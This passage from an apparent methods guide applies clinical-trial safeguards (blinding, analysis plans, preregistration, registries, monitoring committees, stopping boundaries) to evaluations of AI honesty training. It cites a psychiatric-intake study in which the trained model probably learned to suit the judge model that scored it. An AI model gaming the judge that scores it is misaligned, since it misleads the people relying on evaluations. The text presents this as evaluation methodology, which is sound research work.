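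For the final question, the team can learn from IMS III, another open stroke trial. *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) reports that assessors who had not been told the treatment guessed it correctly for 267 of 459 patients (58%). When they were very sure, they were right 24 times out of 28. Bang's index works out at 0.20 for the treated group and 0.08 for the controls. The assessors mostly based their guesses on whether the patient had improved, so some may have guessed correctly only because the treatment worked.

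Van der Ende and colleagues recommend asking for a guess before and after the assessment. They would offer only the names of the treatments as choices and leave out "don't know", because it is a polite answer that makes the result hard to interpret. But guessing before grading might make graders think about the method. The fictional team could avoid this by having other people, who grade nothing, guess from the redacted answers before the real grading begins. If their guesses are much better than chance, the team can still look for clues it missed.

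### When redaction deletes the behaviour

Some clues to which copy was treated are also part of what the team wants to measure. Suppose the honesty training taught the treated copy to write "I'm not certain, but" before a doubtful claim. A careful redactor deletes the phrase because it identifies the copy, and a wrong answer that admitted doubt becomes a confident false statement. If these admissions account for the whole drop from 150 deceptive answers to 90, blind graders will count 150 from both copies and conclude that the training failed.

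Refusals raise the same problem. A redactor can replace several standard refusals with one neutral sentence if the team only wants to know whether the model refused. But the original wording has to stay if the team wants to know whether the model gave an honest reason for refusing.

The team should therefore decide in advance which features belong to the outcome, and leave those unredacted. It can make them less revealing by adding decoys, such as answers the untreated copy gives when told to admit its doubts. Graders would then see "I'm not certain" from both copies, and the team would leave the decoys out of the final count. It is also useful to have a second group grade the unredacted answers, but if the two groups' verdicts differed, the team wouldn't know whether the labels and style had biased the second group or the redactor had removed something that mattered.

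### Blind grading in a psychiatric-intake study

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026) followed much of this procedure. The researchers used simulated patients to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to conduct a first psychiatric interview, then compared it with the untrained version in 60 pairs of text conversations. In each pair, a psychiatrist played the same patient for both versions, in random order and at least 48 hours apart. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. All 120 went to the graders, so nobody could hold back a bad one.

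The graders knew only that the study compared two conversational systems. They did not know the hypothesis, how either model had been trained, which model produced a transcript, or that the transcripts came in pairs. Nobody graded both transcripts in a pair. The researchers labelled the transcripts with random codes, put them in a common format and gave them to each grader in a different order. They had the graders practise on five pilot transcripts, and excluded psychiatrists who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs.

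The researchers could not hide the length of the conversations. The trained model took a median of 60 turns and the untrained one took 8, so a grader could easily have noticed that there were two kinds of transcript. Shortening the long ones would have removed the behaviour being tested, because the training had taught the model to ask more questions, and its largest gains were in taking the patient's history.

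Schmidgall and colleagues checked whether the trained model's advantage was greater in pairs with a larger difference in length. They found no significant correlation (0.18, −0.09 to 0.43). This is only weak reassurance, because the correlation would miss a bonus that graders gave equally to every long transcript. None of the 28 questions on the grading form was about which system the grader thought had produced the transcript. Such a question might have shown whether graders recognised the trained model. Each transcript also had only one grader, so the study could not measure how well graders agreed.

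The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the same transcripts. It preferred the trained version in 55 of the 60 pairs, and its standardised estimate of the improvement was about twice the psychiatrists' (1.48 against 0.71). Gemini 3.1 Pro had supplied the scores used in training, so the trained model had probably learned to suit that judge, and blinding cannot remove that advantage.

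## Fixing the analysis before the groups are revealed

After blind grading, an analyst still has to turn the verdicts into a result. The analyst must decide which answers to leave out, how to handle missing verdicts, whether to analyse some prompts separately and which test to run. An analyst who can see the groups while making these decisions can try several combinations and keep the one that favours the treatment, often without feeling that they are cheating.

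At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a single analysis of a useless treatment has a 5% chance of a false positive. For 20 independent analyses, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. Half of these false positives would make the treatment look harmful, so an analyst who wants to see a benefit has a 1 − 0.975²⁰ chance of finding one, or 40%. Analyses of the same answers overlap, which usually lowers both figures. Lowering the threshold to 0.05/20 would bring the 64% back to about 5%, but readers can only ask for that if they know there were 20 analyses.

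### The statistical analysis plan

Drug trials guard against this with a statistical analysis plan, which states every analysis to be run and is fixed before the groups are revealed. The main rules come from the ICH, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The US regulator, the FDA, published them as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). Nearly two decades later, Gamble, Krishan and colleagues looked for published guidance on what a plan should contain and found none. Their *Guidelines for the Content of Statistical Analysis Plans in Clinical Trials* (2017) lists 55 items, drawn up with the help of trial statisticians, journal editors and regulators.

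Much of the list is administrative, but five items do most to limit the analyst's freedom. The first is the primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, with its timing and any calculation behind it. The second is the analysis population, the patients whose results are counted. E9 favours including everyone the trial randomised, because patients may stop taking a drug when it fails or makes them ill, and leaving them out can make the drug look better than it is. The third is the method for handling missing data, for which E9 states that no method suits every trial. The fourth is the choice of any subgroups to be analysed separately. The fifth is the decision rule, which consists of the test, the threshold and any correction for running several tests.

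The plan then fits into a fixed order of events:

1. The plan's author, a senior statistician and the chief investigator sign it, preferably before the trial has collected any data.
2. After the last patient's last measurement, staff clean the data by chasing missing forms and correcting impossible values.
3. Statisticians carry out a blind review and make any final changes to the plan.
4. Data managers lock the database, so that nobody can alter it.
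5. The key holder reveals the groups, and the statisticians run the planned analyses.

E9 calls for a formal record of when the plan became final and when someone broke the blind. Finalizing the plan first can also work for open trials. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), from ACRO, a trade association of companies that run trials, quotes a newer ICH guideline that requires the full plan to exist "before knowledge of the study results".

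### What may change during blind review

E9 defines blind review as the "checking and assessment of data" between the last observation and the breaking of the blind, to finalise the planned analysis. Reviewers may decide which patients or measurements to exclude, what counts as an outlier, and whether to analyse a measurement or its logarithm. They may also add to the analysis a patient characteristic that other recent research has found important, or switch to a test that does not assume the data follow a bell curve. Changing a main feature of the analysis requires a formal amendment to the trial protocol. According to Gamble and colleagues, blind review is the last opportunity to amend the plan, and researchers must label any later departure from it.

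These changes are safe because the reviewers can't tell which group a change will help, so they can't choose it for its effect on the comparison. If the treatment does nothing, each patient would have had the same result in either group, and the random assignment only decided which label went with it. Whatever rule the reviewers choose from the unlabelled results, a test based on the random assignment still gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, though blind review doesn't guarantee that the rule is sensible.

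The argument fails if the reviewers can work out the groups. E9 calls for special care when effects of the treatment may be visible in the data, such as unusually slow heartbeats in half the patients in a trial of a drug that slows the heart. It also excludes from the review any statisticians who have already seen results by group during the trial.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have the same problem, even though their experiments involve no patients. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how it usually happens: an experimenter whose result disagrees with theory looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the result agrees, without looking for those that remain. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, shows published measurements of one quantity that agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5%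 of the time.

The remedy is to hide the answer until the method is fixed. In the 1930s, F. G. Dunnington was measuring a property of the electron that depended on the angle between two parts of the apparatus. He had his machinist choose an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it exactly only when he was ready to publish. The KTeV experiment did this in software, which displayed

hidden value = ±1 × true value + C

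The program chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. Suppose an analyst in the fictional experiment uses such a display, where the hidden sign is minus and C is 70. If the true gain is 30 answers, the screen shows 40. The analyst tries a new exclusion rule, and the screen shows 45. The true gain has fallen to 25, but the analyst can tell only that the rule changes the result, and has to judge the rule on other grounds.

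Physicists looking for a rare event hide the part of the data where the event should appear. They set their selection rules using the rest of the data, and only then look at the hidden part, a step they call "opening the box."

In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt blind analysis. According to Stanford News (2015), a computer can add random noise, shift the results or scramble the labels. Researchers may do more analysis after seeing the true results, but must report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

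Replacing the names of the groups with codes does little to blind the analyst when everybody expects the effect to go one way. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) describes a scheme in which a colleague tells the analyst which mice belong to group 1 and which to group 2, but not which group had the drug. In a study of honesty training, an analyst who sees 90 deceptive answers in group 1 and 150 in group 2 will guess which group had the training. The key holder should therefore go further and scramble the data, keeping the group labels shuffled among the individual answers until the analysis rules are final.

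### Why cheap experiments need a plan more

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2026) shows how much results can depend on such choices. Its example is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. When people are first asked whether a tower is taller than 900 metres, they tend to guess a greater height than when they are asked about 90 metres.

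Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring with 2,430 versions of one experiment, covering every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On her index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different companies and report that all three show human-like anchoring, which would look like a robustness check.

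Some of this spread is probably real, because models and questions may well differ in how much anchoring they produce. Some extreme values will also turn up by chance among so many versions. Vaccaro offers the spread as an illustration and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. But a reader who sees only one version cannot tell where it lies in the range.

Psychologists have similar freedom in designing and analysing their studies, but they have to recruit and pay more people for each new version. A new version of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Standard benchmarks are just as cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed, so researchers have fewer choices. A team that designs its own test of honesty can change the questions and scoring, then rerun the test quickly and cheaply.

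In 2023, John Horton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the low cost. In a passage that Vaccaro quotes, they find it hard to see the benefit of preregistration (publicly committing to a plan beforehand) when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The strongest point in their favor is that anyone can cheaply repeat such an experiment. However, rerunning the published code repeats only the version the researchers selected, and does not show what happened in the ones they dropped.

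Vaccaro's template for preregistering these experiments asks for:

- the exact version of each model, its settings, and limits on output length and retries
- the full text of every prompt
- the main outcome, the test and the threshold
- for an LLM judge, its version and instructions, and what happens when it refuses or when judges disagree
- rules for refused and malformed answers
- every variation that the researchers will try as a robustness check, all of which they must report
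- a statement that data collection has not begun

Researchers may plan in stages if they write the decision rules first, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. They must also disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is often good preparation, but researchers may have chosen the fifteenth because it produced the answer they expected.

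This disclosure depends on honesty, since a team can run the whole experiment in private and then register the version that worked. In a drug trial the data do not exist when the statisticians sign the plan, but researchers can query a released model before they register anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their method and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In that study, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

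They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which should be none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be half the time. They counted a prompt or setting as a successful hack if it made a model label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or choose the second day at least 53% of the time. The same hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the part they had preregistered themselves, it failed in 6 of 7 cases.

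The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model choosing at random in each of 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times in 31% of attempts. So 69% of such hacks would fail to recur even if the wording of the prompt made no difference, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. Their method does protect against lucky results, but it is less clear whether it also protects against a prompt that reliably biases models.

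The fictional team can't wait for another company to release its model, but it can follow the same principle by registering its plan before it trains new runs and writes new prompts. It could also use the first suitable judge model released after the plan is registered.

### A plan for the 500-prompt experiment

The team wants to compare its honesty training with the sham training on conversations about cooking. Its plan could be this short:

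| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Number of deceptive answers to 500 prompts |
| Runs | Five seeds, each used for both kinds of training. The team tests the last checkpoint and counts all ten runs |
| Prompts | Full text of 500 prompts that no pilot run has used, in an attached file |
| Judge | One named model at a dated version, with its settings and the full text of its instructions. It must end its reply with "deceptive" or "honest" |
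| Refusals | Honest, unless the model gives a false reason for refusing. The team also reports the number of refusals in each run |
| Malformed verdicts | Rerun the judge once with the same settings. Blind review settles the rest |
| Test and threshold | For each seed, the sham run's count minus the treated run's, then a paired t-test on the five differences, two-sided, at the 5% level |
| Subgroups | Medical prompts, as an exploratory analysis only |
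| Pilot runs | Twelve versions of the judge's instructions, tried on 100 other prompts from two earlier runs, with the training method visible |

The refusal rule matters because honesty training may make a model refuse more often. The count of deceptive answers would then fall even if the remaining answers were no more honest. A reader could see this from the number of refusals.

The test compares runs rather than individual answers because the same random variation in training affects all the answers from one run. If runs vary as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 15 answers, the average of five differences has a standard error of 15 × √2 ÷ √5, or about 9.5. With only five differences, the average gain must be at least 2.78 standard errors to pass the t-test, which is 26 answers, or 5.3 percentage points.

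### Settling a malformed-output rule

Suppose the judge is given all 5,000 answers, and 300 of its replies still contain no verdict after the rerun. The team has to decide what to do with these replies without knowing that an average of 10 came from each sham run and 50 from each treated run. The table gives the average result per run under three simple rules.

| Rule for replies without a verdict | Deceptive, sham runs | Deceptive, treated runs | Gain in percentage points |
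|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the answers out | 135 of 490 (27.6%) | 105 of 450 (23.3%) | 4.2 |
| Count them as honest | 135 of 500 (27%) | 105 of 500 (21%) | 6.0 |
| Count them as deceptive | 145 of 500 (29%) | 155 of 500 (31%) | −2.0 |

Only the second rule takes the gain past the threshold, and an analyst who had seen this table could easily justify that rule by pointing out that the judge did not call these answers deceptive.

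The key holder gives the blind reviewers no such table, only the 300 replies in random order, without the name of the run. They notice that every reply stops mid-sentence because the judge reached its length limit while still reasoning. The sensible fix is to have the judge grade those 300 answers again with twice the space, and to send any that still lack a verdict to blind human graders. The reviewers add this rule to the plan and record the date before the key holder reveals the groups. E9 advises checking whether the result depends on how the analysts handled missing values, so the team should also report the results under the three simple rules.

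The replies themselves may reveal the groups. If long, hesitant answers caused the judge to run out of space, a reviewer may guess that the answers came from the treated runs. The key holder could first show only the length and last line of each reply, which is enough to identify the cause. Engineers who have followed the training logs should not take part in the review.

### The objection from exploratory work

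Many discoveries about models begin with something nobody was looking for, and critics worry that preregistration would discourage such work. In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, the physicist Golub (2023) similarly objects to blinding. He argues that systematic errors often come to light only during the analysis, that hiding data makes them harder to find, and that physics has little evidence of the bias blinding is meant to prevent. Physicists on the KTeV experiment had to unblind the sign of their result early to study its errors properly.

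*Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) cites a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but said it can add stress and lengthen projects. AI conferences do not require it, although NeurIPS, one of the largest, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021.

Vaccaro replies that preregistration lets researchers explore as long as they label the results exploratory. They can then register a second experiment to confirm whatever they found. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blind analysis for psychology, which gives researchers who can't foresee their analysis an alternative to preregistration. A data manager hides the outcome, and the analyst can adapt the method to the data until the method is final.

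Golub's complaint is stronger in physics, where new data can take years to collect. In particle physics, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), a team that has tuned its selection rules to maximise a result must discard the data it used for tuning and find more. The fictional team can collect new data in an afternoon if its runs are already trained. It could explore 200 prompts with the groups revealed, follow up anything odd, then write its plan and test the idea on 500 prompts it has never used.

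## Trial registries and data monitoring committees

A team that keeps its analysis plan private can rewrite it after seeing the results without outsiders knowing. It can also abandon an experiment that went badly and never report it. Medicine relies on two kinds of outside body to prevent this. A registry keeps a dated public record of what researchers said they would measure. An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results by treatment group while a trial is running and advises whether to continue.

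### How registration became compulsory

The US National Library of Medicine opened the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. An entry lists the treatments, the planned number of patients, the main outcome and when the researchers will measure it. Researchers can amend an entry, but the site keeps the earlier versions with their dates.

Many trials stayed out of the registry until the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors decided that its journals would not publish a trial that began after July 2005 unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law then required registration for most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required many of them to post their results, normally within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome.

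Compliance with prospective registration is still incomplete. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' prospective registration policy* examined 486 published trials. Of the 417 whose registration timing was clear, 96 (23%) were unregistered or were registered only after researchers had begun measuring the main outcome. Among unregistered trials, 89% reported favourable results, compared with 64% of registered trials. Unregistered trials may also have other faults, so the difference may not be due to registration alone.

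According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, the median delay in posting results fell from 29 months for trials that began in 2007 to 10 months for those that began in 2020. The real fall is probably smaller, because slow teams that started in 2020 may not have posted anything yet. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials legally required to post results, 41% met the deadline and 64% had posted results, either on time or late.

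### Fewer successes after registration

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper examined 55 large trials, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, of drugs and supplements for heart and blood-vessel disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

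The earlier trials probably succeeded more often because their researchers could measure many outcomes and choose the main one afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to make that outcome the main one, about half of the later trials would have counted as successes, close to the earlier 57%.

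Kaplan and Irvin rule out several other explanations for the drop in successful trials. Placebo controls were about as common in the later trials (64%) as in the earlier ones (60%), so the later treatments did not face stronger comparators. Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have produced more successes. Unpublished failures can't explain the drop either, because the institute's large trials are nearly always published.

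The kind of outcome measured also changed. Many early trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. But among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables whose main outcome was illness or death, the share showing a benefit still dropped, from seven of 14 earlier trials to one of 21 later ones.

The later treatments may simply have worked less well, and that possibility is harder to dismiss. Registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, and better routine care may have left less for a new drug to add. Kaplan and Irvin recorded deaths from any cause whatever a trial's main outcome was, so deaths offer a rough check. Significant reductions in deaths appeared in 5 of the 24 earlier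 trials and at most 1 of the 25 later ones. Freedom to choose the main outcome could not have caused that drop, but the numbers are small enough that chance could have.

The study also counts a trial as registered if its entry appeared before publication, which is a weaker condition than registering before the trial started. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but these trials can't show how much.

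### Comparing the entry with the paper

A registry entry does not by itself stop a researcher from registering pain at twelve months as an outcome and reporting pain at three months instead. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for such switches in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of late 2015. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guideline, which requires authors to report the outcomes they planned and declare any changes. For each trial, the team took every outcome listed in the protocol or registry entry written before the trial began and looked for it in the published paper. They counted declared changes as correct reporting.

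Across the 67 trials, researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that these were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a correction.

That 87% sounds worse than it is, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to put a trial on the list, and the team did not judge whether a switch had changed the trial's conclusion. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out a planned main outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in the main outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies checked whether the switching favoured significant results, and found that it did in half the trials.

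The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they use their judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it does not affect the main results.

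Anyone with the two documents could have found these discrepancies, and each trial took between one and seven hours to check. Registration had made the switches visible, but the journals had not assigned anyone to look for them.

### Committees that see the results early

A registry cannot protect the patients in a trial that is going wrong, so somebody has to look at the results while there is still time to act. If the researchers themselves look, they lose their blinding. In 1967 a panel led by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg advised the US National Heart Institute on how to run trials across many hospitals. The Greenberg report recommended having outside experts review each trial's progress and creating a way to end a trial early.

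Committee members are usually doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, sometimes joined by an ethicist. The committee in *Study protocol for a multiarm, randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 trial of exercise for frail older people, is typical, with clinicians and a biostatistician. Before each meeting, the committee receives an open report and a closed report. The open report covers matters such as recruitment, and everyone at the meeting may read it. In general, the closed report gives results by group, and only the committee and the statistician who prepares it may see it. The committee then advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial, but doesn't share the figures behind its advice.

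The committee needs to see results by group because totals can hide harm. Suppose 40 patients have died in a trial of 2,000 older people, about as many as the sponsor expected. Twenty deaths in each group would be no cause for alarm, but 30 on the drug and 10 on the placebo would be. The sponsor sees only the total, so it can't tell which has happened.

The sponsor must not know the interim results because it can still change the trial. It might enrol a different kind of patient, redefine the outcome, or collect follow-up data less carefully. Doctors who heard that the drug was doing better might refuse to have their next patient's treatment assigned at random.

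The latest US guidance is the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that would replace guidance from 2006. It is not yet in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. The FDA requires a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot consent, but strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness. The sponsor sets up the committee, but the committee should be independent of the sponsor and of the people running the trial.

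The draft distinguishes two kinds of harm. Some reactions are so unusual that a single case suggests the drug caused it, and the sponsor's own safety staff can spot them. Others, such as a heart attack in a 70-year-old, could easily have happened without the drug, so only a comparison of the groups can show whether the drug causes more of them. The draft also warns that a committee may be of little value in a short trial, which could end before the members have met.

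Some trials have no data monitoring committee. *Non-inferiority, randomised, open-label clinical trial on the effectiveness of transurethral microwave thermotherapy* describes a plan to compare two prostate treatments. The organisers expected minimal risk and formed no committee, so the research team itself reviews the accumulating data and decides whether to modify or stop the trial. That may be safe enough for the patients, but it allows the team to stop when the results look good.

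### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

Stopping when the results look good is a problem even for honest researchers. Suppose a committee tests a useless drug after each fifth of the patients, and stops the trial as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test statistic at look k is

Zₖ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ) / √k

Each X is the difference between the groups in one fifth of the patients, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the drug does nothing. A false positive occurs if Z goes beyond 1.96 in either direction at any of the five looks, and the chance of this is about 14%. Five independent tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, but these tests overlap because each look includes all the earlier patients. The chance of a false positive rises to 19% with ten looks, and a researcher who never stopped looking would eventually find a significant result.

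Statisticians account for repeated looks at trial data by setting a stricter boundary for statistical significance at each look. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that the boundary should be the same at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that it should start very high and come down. Both schemes keep the overall false-positive rate across five looks at 5%.

| Look | Pocock: Z must exceed | P-value needed | O'Brien–Fleming: Z must exceed | P-value needed |
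|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

If a trial runs to the end, the O'Brien–Fleming scheme is only slightly stricter than the usual test, with a threshold of 0.041 rather than 0.05. It also makes it hard to stop a trial because of results from a few early patients. This matters because a trial that stops as soon as it crosses a boundary has often done so when chance favored the treatment, and so tends to overestimate the benefit.

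### The Women's Health Initiative, 2002

In the 1990s, many doctors prescribed hormones to women after the menopause partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative tested this by giving 16,608 women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. The main outcome was coronary heart disease, and the main harm the researchers feared was breast cancer. The trial's monitoring plan used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for stopping the trial early, and required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

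By late 1999 the monitoring committee had seen slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among the women on hormones. The increases had not crossed any stopping boundary, so the trial continued, and the investigators told participants about them in 2000 and 2001. On 31 May 2002, at the tenth interim analysis, the test statistic for breast cancer harm reached 3.19, past its boundary of 2.32. An index that combined the main harms and benefits also suggested overall harm. The committee recommended stopping the trial, which had followed the women for an average of 5.2 years.

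The investigators reported in *JAMA* that, per 10,000 women a year, there were 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The hazard ratio for breast cancer was 1.26, with an unadjusted 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.59. Adjusting for the repeated looks at the data and the number of outcomes widened the interval to 0.83 to 1.92, which includes 1.00, meaning no effect. The statistic that crossed the boundary gave more weight to later cases, because cancers take years to develop.

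The evidence of harm fell short of the standard that a new drug must meet to prove a benefit, but stopping the trial was still reasonable. The women were healthy and were taking the drug to prevent disease, the promised heart benefit had not appeared, and waiting for certainty would have meant more cancers. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, continued until 2004. In Kaplan and Irvin's collection, the combined-hormone trial is the only one after 2000 to show significant harm on its main outcome.

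The committee kept the interim results secret, but clinic gynaecologists had to learn the treatment assignments of 3,444 women in the hormone group, compared with 548 in the placebo group. They needed this information mostly to manage bleeding, which hormones often cause.

### What AI companies have agreed to, and what the law requires

AI companies are about to have outside auditors, whose job overlaps with that of a monitoring committee. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a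 committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord also doesn't define who may do the work or what independence means, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. An auditor could examine controls it helped to design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's objection is sound, although his firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

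Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must pay for an independent audit every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's RAISE Act does not require audits, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with laws that rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

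Neither the accord nor the two state laws appear to require a developer to specify in advance which outcomes a safety test will measure, or to keep graders from knowing which model or method they are grading. The accord's published terms mention neither requirement, and neither do the law firms' accounts of the state laws. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised, even if the company picked the favourable outcomes afterwards and its own engineers graded the answers knowing which model or method had produced them.

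The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a company committed in its framework to registering its evaluations beforehand and grading them blind, an auditor checking compliance could verify that it had done so. But because the company writes its own framework, it can make the audit easier to pass by committing to less.

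### A registry of alignment evaluations

A registry for alignment research would need to include only the evaluations that a developer intends to cite as evidence that a model is safe or that a training method works. Registering every exploratory run as well would add thousands of entries and make the important ones hard to find.

| What the entry records before the test | What a checker compares it with afterwards |
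|---|---|
| Base model, training method and the comparison, such as sham training | Logs of the training runs |
| Main outcome, for example the number of deceptive answers to 500 prompts | The first result that the report presents |
| A fingerprint of the file of prompts | The prompts in the test records |
| Who or what grades the answers, and who is blind to the method | Instructions and records from the grading |
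| Number of runs, grounds for exclusion and when testing stops | The runs that the report counts |
| The date by which results are due | Whether any results have appeared |

A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file of test prompts without revealing the prompts. Any change to the file would change the fingerprint, as with the software in a secure enclave, so the developer can later show an auditor that the prompts did not change. This removes the usual excuse that publishing a plan would spoil a secret test.

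The last row may do the most good. If the fictional team's company ran 20 evaluations of its honesty training and published only the one that succeeded, readers of the paper would have no reason to suspect it, but they could find the other 19 in the registry, listed with overdue results.

As with any preregistration, a company could still run all 20 in private and register only the best one. An AI evaluation may leave no trace outside the company's servers, but the auditors that the six companies are hiring could compare the logs there with what the company registered. If the logs showed an unregistered test run a week before a registered one with the same prompts, the company would need to explain it.

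Someone would also have to compare the entries with the reports, or the registry would end up like the one that *COMPare* examined. Goldacre and colleagues needed about four hours per comparison, taking the middle of their range. At that rate, checking 1,000 evaluations a year would take 4,000 hours, or the work of two or three people. A language model could do a first pass, with a person confirming each discrepancy before the registry publishes it. The registry should then post the discrepancy beside the entry, because asking the publication that printed the report to correct it worked for 40% of the letters in *COMPare*.

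### When a monitoring committee has a job

A benchmark that takes an hour is too short for a monitoring committee to be useful, for the reason the FDA gives about short trials, but repeated looks at the results are still a problem. If the fictional team's engineers check the tally after every 100 of their 500 prompts and stop as soon as the honesty training is significantly ahead, they run about the same 14% risk of a false positive as the careless drug trial. A script that hides the results until the last verdict is in prevents this more simply than any stopping boundary.

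Suppose a company trains two large models in parallel for several months, one with a new alignment method, and tests both for deception every two weeks. Engineers who see the scores may adjust the training data for the new method only, or stop its run when its scores look good. They still need technical measurements to keep the runs working, much as trial staff need to know how recruitment is going. The company could give the engineers these measurements in an open report and send the deception scores for each method to an outside committee in a closed report.

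The strongest case for a committee is a staged release, in which real people are exposed to the model. Suppose the company gives half of its users the treated model and half the old one, in five stages of increasing size, and plans to compare serious complaints after each stage. After the second, staff count 60 complaints, about what they expected. The committee's closed report shows that 42 came from users of the treated model and 18 from users of the old one. With equal numbers of conversations in each group, the test statistic is roughly

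Z = (42 − 18) / √(42 + 18) = 3.1

A committee using the O'Brien–Fleming boundary for the second look, 3.23, would let the release go on to more users, while one using Pocock's boundary, 2.41, would stop it. The company should choose between them before the first stage. As in the hormone trial, it should set a lower boundary for harm than for benefit, because pausing a release for a few weeks does far less harm than exposing millions more people to a worse model.

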